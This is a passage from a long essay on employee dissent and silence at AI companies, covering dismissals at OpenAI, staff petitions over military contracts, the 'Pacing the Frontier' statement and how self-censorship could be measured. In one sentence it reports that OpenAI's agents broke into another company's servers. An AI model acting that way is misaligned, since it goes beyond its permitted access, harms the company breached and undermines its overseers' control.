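Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals, and what people inside and outside the company were saying about them, had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as before. Wang was blunter about the lesson for those still at OpenAI, saying that if you raise concerns or work closely with outside groups, "you could be next, without being told why". The three could hear from former colleagues, but they no longer worked at OpenAI and had an obvious interest in the matter. They gave no names or numbers, and could hardly have done so without exposing the people concerned.

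They also said that until the week they left, staff could disagree openly and raise safety concerns, and the company encouraged them to consult independent organizations. According to the letter, this openness dated back to OpenAI's founding, but other former employees remember the company differently. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign the exit agreement, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI. He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Fortune separately reported that by August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within months. Wang herself wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances.

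These accounts may conflict less than they seem. Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025, after the events Kokotajlo described, and the culture could have improved in between. Speaking freely in a team is also easier than publishing, and one team may be much more open than another. The three would have been less likely to notice a chilling effect if their own managers welcomed their work. But if OpenAI was already less open than they thought, the October dismissals would account for only part of any silence there now.

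Some employees have kept talking since the dismissals. Fortune found the debate continuing inside OpenAI a week later. The insiders who told Mills they were worried about unreleased models did so in November. This suggests that not everyone was too frightened to speak, although a frightened employee might talk to a journalist anonymously instead of objecting under her own name.

The move towards anonymity had begun well before October. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists, six of them involving OpenAI. It says anonymous reports now far outnumber public ones. One of the 16 concerned a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team had built to search internal messages, emails and documents and identify who had seen information that later appeared in the press. AIWI drew on public sources and did not ask the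 companies to confirm them. If the account is accurate, employees who go to journalists because speaking openly feels dangerous might be easier to identify than they expect.

OpenAI could check the claim about fear better than anyone outside the company. It could count how many concerns its staff raised and how often they contacted evaluators in the months before and after the dismissals, and compare the safety teams with teams that never deal with outsiders. If the counts fell only among the safety teams, that would support the letter. Someone would also have to read a sample of the conversations to tell whether staff had stopped saying useful things or had only stopped sharing what they should never have shared.

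The three had made specific requests, so colleagues could see whether OpenAI met them. They asked the company to bring in outside auditors as it had promised, keep its models monitorable, and set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations. The research leader agreed with these recommendations in the memo. The three had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it did not, and METR is one of the embedded assessors. The protocols OpenAI published in November cover the assessors' discussions with employees, so staff who deal with these groups have more written guidance than Korbak says he had in the summer.

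The letter had also warned that OpenAI might give auditors much narrower access, and this warning was more accurate. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the program as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, without mentioning Sam Altman's stronger promise of 12 September. OpenAI may have narrowed the access for ordinary security reasons, but an employee who already suspected that it wanted less contact with outsiders would probably see the change as further evidence.

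## Employee letters and petitions as collective voice

An employee who no longer knows which conversations could get her fired may still sign a letter that hundreds of her colleagues have signed. If she complains privately, one manager learns that one person is worried. A petition shows management how many people are worried and shows each signatory who else agrees. It also lowers each signatory's risk, because a company can dismiss one critic much more easily than 500.

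*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes how an employee petition can start. In February 2026 Alex Turner, then a research scientist at the company, posted a message in a staff discussion channel against letting the US military use Google's models for any lawful purpose. He posted partly to create common knowledge that people who disliked such contracts were not alone, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He understood that Google frowned on organising through large channels, so he wrote privately to the people who had reacted. Within a day or two, he and a few friends had about 250 signatures on a petition. Reacting with a heart carried almost no risk, but it helped Turner identify colleagues he could ask to take the greater risk of signing.

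The number of signatures is a minimum for the number of people who agree, because some worried employees will be too frightened to sign and others never hear of the letter. A low count can also do harm. If 5 people in a company of 100 sign, the other worried employees may conclude that hardly anyone shares their view, when most of them were waiting for someone else to go first.

### Designing a petition

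The people who draft a petition determine who can sign it by choosing its demands. In 2026 some Google employees asked their leaders to rule out two military uses of AI, and others later asked them to refuse all classified work. A colleague who accepts some military work could sign the first letter but not the second. Outsiders can also draft what employees sign. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy prepared a court brief supporting Anthropic, and employees of competing companies signed it in a personal capacity.

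Organisers also need to check that signatories work where they claim to, since one invented name would give management an excuse to dismiss the whole list. An email from a work account would prove it but leave a record on the employer's servers. An anonymous signatory therefore usually has to trust at least one organiser with her name.

Named signatures carry more weight with colleagues, who can see whether people they respect have signed. But many signers withhold their names. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, about half the signatures on a letter by Google and OpenAI staff about military AI were anonymous when it had just over 450. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that a third of those who signed a Google letter that April asked for anonymity because they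 feared retaliation.

Organisers can make it easier to go first by holding back all the names until enough people have signed. Suppose 60 people in a company are worried. Five would sign alone, ten would sign if they saw at least 10 other names, and 45 would sign if they saw at least 30. If the list is public from the start, the five sign and nobody follows. If the organiser instead promises to publish no names until more than 30 people have signed, all 60 can safely sign. The method depends on trust in the organiser, who would be left holding a secret list of dissenters if too few people signed.

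The letter by Google and OpenAI staff kept gaining signatures after it became public. The Decoder counted nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google at an early stage, and by 10 March there were almost 900 in all. Early signatures may have encouraged later ones, which would be the spiral of silence in reverse, though some people may simply have heard of the letter late. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, by contrast, had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out and 1,171 later, so publicity can't have persuaded many of the people who signed it.

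### Project Maven and the protests after it

Google employees won the best-known victory of this kind in 2018. In a letter that April, around 4,000 of them asked the company to cancel its contract for Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. They also asked Google to promise that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018).

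Google at first defended the Maven contract. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, tried to reassure staff at a company meeting. A spokesman said most people had signed before the company could explain the work, which it called "non-offensive", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. About a dozen employees then resigned. On 1 June Greene told her staff that "there will be no follow-on to Maven" when the contract ended in March 2019, Fortune (2018) reported. Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) describes a celebratory email sent that afternoon to the people who had signed.

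The signatories got less than they had asked for, because Google finished the contract instead of cancelling it. Google also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, but not all military work. Still, Turner writes that the principles led Google to drop a bid for another contract later that year, worth $10 billion.

Microsoft's employees were less successful. In February 2019 a group of them demanded that the company cancel a US army contract worth up to $479 million. The contract was for a version of HoloLens, a headset that lays digital images over what the wearer sees, and the employees objected to building a product that would help soldiers kill. Within days Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms.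 Microsoft kept the contract, and in 2021 the army gave it a production deal worth up to $22 billion.

The protests over Israel were longer and more bitter. Google and Amazon share a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In April 2024, after years of letters had failed to end the contract, employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. Google fired about 50 people. The company said all of them had taken part in the disruption, while the organisers said some had only been standing nearby. If the organisers were right, employees could lose their jobs just for being near a protest.

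Microsoft also dismissed employees in 2025, some for interrupting its anniversary celebrations in April and others after an August sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. In September it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The protesters had wanted Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military, but it did not. The protests may have made the company more willing to act, but the published evidence about one customer seems to have mattered more. At both companies the dismissals followed disruption rather than the signing of a letter, so an employee could still think it fairly safe to sign.

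### The 2026 letters about the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove two limits from its contract, one on mass surveillance within the United States and one on weapons that kill without human control. Anthropic refused, despite the Pentagon's threat to label it a supply-chain risk, which would stop military contractors from using its products.

*We Will Not Be Divided*, a letter that Google and OpenAI staff wrote in response, asked the leaders of both companies to refuse the same demands. The staff evidently saw the risk that the Pentagon would play the companies off against each other, as in the race described earlier. About 800 signatories worked at Google and 100 at OpenAI. The day after the letter appeared, Sam Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). But within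 hours of the Pentagon's move against Anthropic, OpenAI signed its own deal. It said the deal kept similar limits, though critics found wide loopholes in the wording.

Customers boycotted ChatGPT, employees objected, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Because the boycott was happening at the same time, it is impossible to say how much staff contributed to the apology and the promise to renegotiate.

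At Google, meanwhile, Turner guessed that management would not care if 100 ordinary engineers left, but might if a few people it could not replace were ready to go. He therefore addressed his 250 signatures to one man, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support autonomous weapons. Turner wanted Dean to feel that colleagues were behind him. Dean did sign the court brief in support of Anthropic, breaking with Google's public silence. Turner also hoped that Dean would threaten to resign over a deal with the Pentagon. He infers from the outcome that Dean never did, but he could not see what Dean said in private.

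Senior managers kept telling Turner that Google would not agree to "all lawful use". In late April, when news leaked that a deal was close, more than 580 employees, including more than 20 directors or vice-presidents, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. The signatories argued that Google could not see what the military did with its models on a network cut off from the internet. Google signed the deal anyway, almost immediately. Under the contract, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but Google has no power to veto lawful uses. Turner learned of the deal late at night from a group chat and soon resigned. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had signed the April letter, left in October over the military contracts, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind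 Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

### Why Google yielded in 2018 and not in 2026

The April 2026 letter had drawn about 1,000 signatures by early May, far fewer than the 4,000 for Maven. This doesn't necessarily mean fewer people objected. Google did not announce the deal internally, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had not heard of the letter. A former employee who resigned over Maven said Google had since closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. She also thought layoffs had weakened the staff's position.

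Timing also mattered. In 2018 employees knew about the contract almost a year before it ended, and Google could concede by letting it lapse. In 2026 most employees heard about the classified deal only when it was nearly complete.

Yielding would also have cost Google more in 2026 than in 2018. Maven was worth a few million dollars, whereas The Next Web puts the market for classified AI in the tens of billions. Google had watched the Pentagon punish Anthropic for refusing, and could point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. In February 2025 it had removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing global competition. Google had mostly avoided military AI when the 2018 signatories asked it to stay out, but by 2026 it had spent years getting into the business that employees were asking it to leave.

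The Maven protest still had an effect eight years later. In March 2026 the New York Times, quoted by Turner, reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had previously dropped a contract after protests. The court brief added to their worry. Their hesitation lasted a few weeks, although the employees could not persuade Google itself.

### *Pacing the Frontier* and whether it was dissent

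The July 2026 statement was addressed to the US government rather than to an employer. The signatories asked it to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were not asking anyone to slow down yet, but wanted a way to do so later, because no company or country would want to slow down alone. Of the 1,171 signatories, Korbak and colleagues counted 394, about a third, who worked at OpenAI.

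One objection is that employees are hardly dissenting if their bosses have signed too. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta all signed. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement. An engineer at either company took little risk by signing, and some may have signed because it looked good.

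Suppose that 50 of a company's 100 employees are worried. If the chief executive has signed a statement, 60 percent of the worried employees and 20 percent of the others also sign, giving 30 worried signers and 10 others. If he opposes the statement, 20 percent of the worried employees and 2 percent of the others sign, giving 10 worried signers and 1 other. A signature is better evidence of worry in the second case, but the first list reveals three times as many worried employees to one another.

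So the objection is right about dissent, but the statement is still useful. John Schulman valued it as a way to establish common knowledge, and executives' signatures contribute to that. Employees whose leaders signed can now also cite those signatures when they argue for a delay, much as staff at the Danish bank quoted the bank's slogans. Signing was not equally safe everywhere. Meta declined to comment on the statement and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), so employees there could not be sure that their employers approved. It would help to know whether the anonymous signatures came mainly from those two companies.

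A more serious weakness is that the statement contained no demands on the companies themselves. An executive could sign it and train the next model on the same schedule. Schulman noticed this gap and wrote that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. The statement is little evidence of whether staff would oppose their own managers, which the military letters had tested only a few months earlier.

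### OpenAI's president and his political donations

OpenAI employees opposed the company's president, Greg Brockman, over politics. He and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The group had campaigned against state AI laws and spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written one.

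Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that staff raised the matter with the company's global affairs team and, at a tense meeting in May 2026, pressed its head, Chris Lehane, to explain how OpenAI was connected to Leading the Future. On 1 June, OpenAI published a statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). In it, the company said that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity, that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had insight into its operations, and that no outside political group spoke for it. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, an article based on internal messages, writes that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of the statement that day.

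Several employees publicly welcomed the statement. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with it and disliked much of what he had heard about the group. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, pointed out that staff could now show the statement to people in Congress.

Transformer found the statement incomplete. Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC, and the director of an affiliated group had written in May that OpenAI was one of its four funders. Leading the Future denied any of its groups had ever received money from OpenAI, and the company said Lehane had no current role. Staff had got the company to distance itself publicly, but they could not check how complete the separation was.

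Employees may have had more influence on OpenAI's own policy. The company had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability. After employees expressed disappointment, it dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill. There may be other reasons for the change, since the company was also coming to favour strict state laws as a model for federal ones.

Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports candidates who want tighter safety rules, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that, so the total is a poor measure of how many colleagues agreed with him. It was also less than 1 percent of what the Brockmans had given. But US law makes such donations public, under the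 donor's name and employer, so these seven people were willing to oppose their president openly and at their own expense. That is a stronger sign of conviction than signing a letter. In July, before the October dismissals, Sneha Revanur, who runs the advocacy group Encode, took the donations as a sign that OpenAI's staff felt free to contradict their leaders.

### When petitions have moved a company

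The number of signatures is a poor guide to a letter's success. Google ignored its roughly 800 signatories in February 2026, while OpenAI, which had about 100, at least promised to change its contract. OpenAI was under more outside pressure because customers were abandoning ChatGPT, whereas Google's deal drew less attention from the press and the public. Employees seem to do best when customers or journalists are pressing for the same thing, although that makes it hard to know whose pressure worked.

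Companies have also yielded more readily when the demands were easy to meet. Google could let a small contract expire, and OpenAI could publish a statement about a group that it said it did not control. The main exception is the November 2023 letter, which won Altman's return because OpenAI's staff could all have left for Microsoft. No later letter carried a threat on that scale. Turner's plan for Dean was an attempt to make a similar threat with one person.

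These cases are few, and people remember the petitions that became public. If a company quietly drops a project after an internal letter, the public might never find out. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources. Google's staff may have influenced such decisions privately.

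Even a clear victory may not last. Google dropped its pledge on weapons after less than seven years, and the employees who had won it could not stop the removal. Some of DeepMind's staff in Britain drew that lesson after the Pentagon deal. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union's members there who voted backed a bid for recognition, which would cover about 1,000 people. Google stressed that its staff as a whole had not voted. The union asked for the old pledge to be restored, for an independent ethics body, and for each employee's right to refuse a project on moral grounds. That right would let employees refuse such work without first winning the support of thousands of colleagues.

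## How silence differs between safety-focused and other AI companies

In February 2026, about eight times as many people at Google as at OpenAI signed a letter about military AI. In July, 330 people at OpenAI and 191 at Google signed *Pacing the Frontier* on the day it came out. Whether employees speak out seems to depend on the subject as well as the company.

One explanation is the spiral of silence, in which people hide views they think are unpopular. If this happens at AI companies, the hidden views should differ between them. An employee worried about risks would probably keep quiet at a company where ambition and speed are the norm. Where worry is the norm, an employee may instead hide a belief that the risks are overstated, or that her company should slow down or not exist.

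Suppose two companies each have 50 worried and 50 calm employees. At one, everyone assumes that calm is normal, so 90 percent of the calm employees speak but only 30 percent of the worried ones do. An outsider hears from 45 calm employees and 15 worried ones, and concludes that a quarter of the staff are worried. At the other, everyone assumes that worry is normal, so the percentages are reversed and three quarters of the staff seem worried, even though opinion is evenly split at both companies.

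But the companies may differ because people choose where to work. Anthropic is the clearest example of a safety-focused developer, meaning a frontier developer founded or publicly presented as a way to reduce the risks of AI. Its founders left OpenAI because they thought it paid too little attention to safety, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports. A company with that history will attract people who worry about AI and put off those who find the worry silly. If nearly everyone there is worried, there may be few unworried employees to silence.

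### Jacob Coxon and the fear of extinction at Anthropic

Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, though he had spent only four months at Anthropic when he resigned in September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but for different reasons. According to Nolan, he thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" and believed no rival would be as careful.

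Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon did not call the safety work at either company fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction. Days later Dario Amodei proposed that companies and countries coordinate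 a slowdown, although he did not want a complete halt.

So fear of extinction was not the silenced view at Anthropic. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager there, had already written beside her signature in July that the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans was "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do" without knowing how to control them. The public may still have heard a milder version than colleagues did, which would be restraint towards outsiders rather than silence among colleagues. Coxon describes leading AI figures who sounded cautious in public and frightened in private, according to Vesti.az's Russian-language account of his posts, *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»*.

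This openness fits the hypothesis but only weakly supports it. An employee who warns of extinction at Meta is questioning the company's plans, whereas an employee who does so at Anthropic is repeating part of the company's reason for existing. One would therefore expect to hear the warning at Anthropic whether or not anyone there was hiding a different view.

A better test is whether staff who think the danger is exaggerated feel free to say so. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true at Anthropic, a junior engineer who found Hubinger's estimate absurd would disagree with her superiors as well as her peers. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* that some of the hundreds of industry observers who responded to Coxon had doubts, but the two Anthropic employees she and Nolan quote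 both agreed with him.

Mild disagreement seems acceptable. Jeremy Hadfield, who works at Anthropic, signed the July statement but commented that he did not believe the current pace of development was dangerous yet. He still wanted the option to slow down, so he was not disagreeing much with his colleagues. An employee who thought pacing was a mistake would not have signed.

### Shaya Zarkesh's letter to his former colleagues

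Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He left around the end of August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. In November, Zarkesh (2026) explained in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* why that doubt had been hard to reach.

Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic's founders sincerely thought the world would be safer if the people building powerful AI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. But anyone who believes that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good also has an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and can use that reason to justify weakening a safety policy. In his account, the company first doubted whether it should work on making models more capable, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to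 see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also removed a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions.

He believes Anthropic has accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, pressuring OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese developers strong models to imitate. He also believes its harsh view of competitors and of China has hampered cooperation.

Zarkesh's argument about that distrust is the part most relevant to silence. Anthropic justifies building powerful models largely by saying that it can't trust others to lead. If its staff came to trust OpenAI more, they would find their own work harder to defend. Zarkesh thinks this gives both the company and its staff a reason to stay pessimistic about rivals. People who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. He writes that he felt this himself, and did not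 appreciate how motivated his own reasoning was until he had left.

Much of this is closer to groupthink than to silence. But he was already questioning Anthropic's impact while he worked there, and 凤凰网 reports that he had described its culture as a "hive mind". He is a better example of the hypothesis if he kept this view to himself than if he shared it with colleagues. His essay is stronger evidence that a belief was hard to question than that people feared the consequences of questioning it.

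Another possible explanation for his change of mind is the hundreds of conversations he had in the three months after leaving, with employees of other AI companies, people in AI safety and journalists. Those conversations may have freed him from Anthropic's assumptions or introduced him to a new group's. He also notes that few people leave Anthropic, so its staff have few former colleagues to tell them how the company looks from outside.

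Zarkesh praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work with politicians and the precedents it has set for transparency. He also credits it with real sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run, giving outside evaluators access and moving many researchers to safety work. These weaken any claim that people at Anthropic cannot discuss slowing down. Mills found that some insiders even want the companies to stop training new models, though they told her so anonymously.

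Amodei's usual defence is what he calls a race to the top, in which a leading developer's safety advances spread to its rivals. Zarkesh replies that a company can't easily lead by example once it has alienated the people it hopes to influence. According to 凤凰网, he complains that Amodei devoted only one sentence of an essay to an important safety disclosure by OpenAI.

Amodei has sounded less dismissive at other times. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that at a conference in September he called it tempting to attack a competitor after a safety incident and recommended that companies examine their own record instead. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both supported his proposal for a slowdown that month. Chief executives can still be courteous in public while their staff distrust one another, and Zarkesh says he saw such distrust.

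### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

Coxon's remark about OpenAI shows how hard it is to tell from the outside what people privately think. If worried people there kept quiet because they thought worry was unpopular, they would have looked to him like people who had not grasped the danger. His impression could be correct, or it could be the kind of misreading that produces pluralistic ignorance.

By July, worry about the pace of AI was respectable at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, by Altman's account, the company helped shape the wording. Since the October dismissals, the riskier subject at OpenAI may be what employees can tell outside evaluators, which is a matter of rules rather than unpopular beliefs.

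The signals at Google were mixed. Senior figures at Google DeepMind signed, and one signatory, Stephanie Chan, pointed out that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had publicly supported the ability to slow down. Another, Swante Scholz, wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. His comment came closer to criticizing an employer than most on the list. Google's staff had also openly petitioned against its military contracts, so it is hard to argue that its culture suppresses dissent in general.

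Meta comes closest to fitting the other half of the hypothesis. Days before the July statement, Mark Zuckerberg launched an advertising campaign about the bright future of AI. Osmonbekov (2026) calls it an "optimism blitz" in *‘Call us whatever the hell you want’*. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist for AI, signed the statement anyway and warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks".

Zuckerberg responded on 15 September to the calls for a slowdown that followed Coxon's resignation. He argued that each company has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, because customers do not want agents that ignore their wishes and companies face heavy liability for harm. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he also cited Meta's decision to delay an AI agent by several months. "We didn't call for everyone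 else to do this before we would," he wrote.

Zuckerberg was rejecting a coordinated slowdown, which the July statement had not asked for. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, signed the statement but called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed" and possibly never necessary, so she and Zuckerberg might agree about what to do this year. Zhao seems to disagree with Zuckerberg more than she does, but people at Meta could at least see that someone very senior had expressed worry and stayed in his job.

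Other pressures at Meta could keep people quiet about almost anything. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports that the company cut about 8,000 jobs in the spring, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people to different work. Employees also accused it of surveillance because of an internal programme to train AI. A researcher who fears the next round of layoffs may avoid every controversy, whatever she thinks her colleagues believe. One Meta signatory, Mathieu Lariviere, ended his comment by saying that he did not speak for the company and that nobody should hold it accountable for his opinion.

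Evidence is scarcest for xAI, which is now part of Musk's SpaceXAI. In July, only 18 signatories came from companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so xAI had very few, if any. Yet Musk supported Amodei's proposal two months later. His staff may not have been worried, or may have been unsure of his opinion in July, or the organisers may have had few contacts there.

### What the signatures measure

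The number of signatures depends on what a statement asks for, as an earlier one helps to show. In October 2025, it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts the current staff who signed.

| Company | Staff who signed the October 2025 call for a ban | Staff who signed in July 2026 | Anonymous share in July | Leaders' position on pacing in 2026 |
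|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 533 | 24% | Chief executive signed |
| OpenAI | 4 | 330 | 18% | Chief scientist signed; company helped with the wording |
| Google | 5, all at Google DeepMind | 191 | 35% | Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer signed |
| Meta | 0 | 62 | 18% | Chief scientist signed; chief executive later opposed a coordinated slowdown |
| xAI | 0 | Very few, if any | Unknown | Musk later backed a slowdown |

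Nobody in the corporate leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had signed the October call for a ban. Six people at Anthropic signed it, while 533 signed the July statement. The increase probably wasn't all due to a change of opinion, because the July statement asked for far less and leaders had approved it. OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company's servers that month, which may have worried people who had been calm before. It isn't possible to tell from the two totals how much each of these factors contributed.

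Adjusting for headcount improves the comparison only slightly. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it listed in November, so roughly one in ten signed. Meta's spring cuts imply that about 72,000 people remained, of whom fewer than one in 1,000 signed. But most of Meta's employees work on products such as Instagram and have little to do with frontier models. If only 620 people at Meta had worked closely enough on the subject to consider signing, its rate would have equalled Anthropic's. The equivalent number for Google is about 1,900, and OpenAI would match Anthropic with a total staff of about 3,300. Without a sound count of the people doing comparable work at each company, a ranking by headcount mostly reflects how many employees work on other products.

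Even an exact headcount would not be enough to work out how many staff agreed, because the share who sign is the share who agree multiplied by the chance that someone who agrees will sign. Anthropic's 10 percent could mean that 20 percent agreed and half of them signed, or that 80 percent agreed and one in eight of them signed.

The anonymous signatures give some idea of how risky signing felt. Google and Meta, which did not publicly endorse the statement, accounted for only 78 of the 267. But Google's signatories were about twice as likely as OpenAI's to withhold their names, which suggests that signing felt less safe at Google. Meta's low rate of anonymity is harder to interpret. Zhao's example may have reassured people, or those who were most afraid may not have signed because they distrusted the promise of anonymity.

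### Junior staff at safety organizations

In April 2026, James-Hartree (2026), in *[Research Request] “Prestige Tax*, appealed for responses to an anonymous survey on self-censorship in places where worry about AI is the norm. The survey is for interns, junior researchers and others with less than five years' experience at safety organizations such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. It covers what people withhold, such as technical disagreements, basic questions or criticism of the organization, and why.

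James-Hartree suspects that people stay quiet more because of rank than because their opinions are unpopular. A junior researcher may keep quiet in front of someone whose papers she studied at university, for fear of looking naive. She could agree with everyone about the danger of AI and still hide that she doesn't follow an argument. If many people do this, a safety-focused organization could have a serious problem with silence that has nothing to do with forbidden views.

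James-Hartree promised to share combined results, but the post contains none. Any results could be skewed because people who feel silenced are more likely to answer an appeal about silence, and James-Hartree tells them beforehand that self-censorship is probably a significant problem. The post also misstates the 85 percent figure from Milliken and colleagues by attributing all of that silence to fear of social consequences. The survey covers independent safety groups, so it could not establish whether Anthropic differs from Meta.

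### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would ask people in the same kinds of job at each company the same anonymous questions. It would have to cover views in both directions: that AI could cause a catastrophe, that the danger is overstated, that the company should slow down even if its rivals do not, and that the company does more harm than good. For each view, respondents would say whether they held it, how many colleagues they thought held it, and whether they had shared it with anyone who could act on it.

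A survey only about safety concerns would test just half of the hypothesis. It might find plenty of silence at Meta and little at Anthropic, because it would omit the views Anthropic's staff would be expected to hide. The hypothesis would gain support if staff at each company most often withheld the views whose popularity they most underestimated, and if those views differed between companies. If junior staff withheld every kind of view more than senior staff did, rank would be the better explanation.

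The samples would need to be fairly large. Suppose that 30 percent of worried employees at one company and 40 percent at another have told nobody who could act. Researchers would need answers from about 360 worried people at each company to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If half of the staff are worried, reaching 360 would take about 720 responses per company. Researchers would also need to know who declined to answer, since the most frightened people may distrust any survey.

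Researchers who change employers could help to separate the effects of a company's culture from the effects of whom it hires. Several have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, as Coxon did, and an interviewer could ask them which opinions they voiced at one company and withheld at the other. If the same person hid different views in each place, hiring could not be the whole explanation. Comparing companies after Zuckerberg's post on 15 September could show whether leaders' views influence what staff are willing to say. If they do, Meta's researchers should have become less willing to discuss a coordinated slowdown, while researchers at companies whose leaders supported one should not have.

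## Internal practices that bring concerns to the surface

A survey comparing silence at Anthropic and Meta could also change what employees do if they see the results. It could help those who stay quiet because they misjudge what their colleagues think, but employees who expect punishment need protection. An anonymous hotline is meant to offer that protection, but it may not bring in new concerns from employees who stay quiet because they believe nobody agrees with them.

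### Showing staff what their colleagues think

The most direct remedy for employees misjudging their colleagues' opinions is an anonymous survey with two questions. Before a release, a company could ask each employee whether she would delay the model by a month and what percentage of her colleagues she thinks would say yes. It would then send both results to everyone at once. If most employees would delay, the worried ones would learn that they are the majority.

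An experiment in Saudi Arabia suggests that such a correction can change behaviour. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott brought together 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. In private, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the informed men, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the rest. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives.

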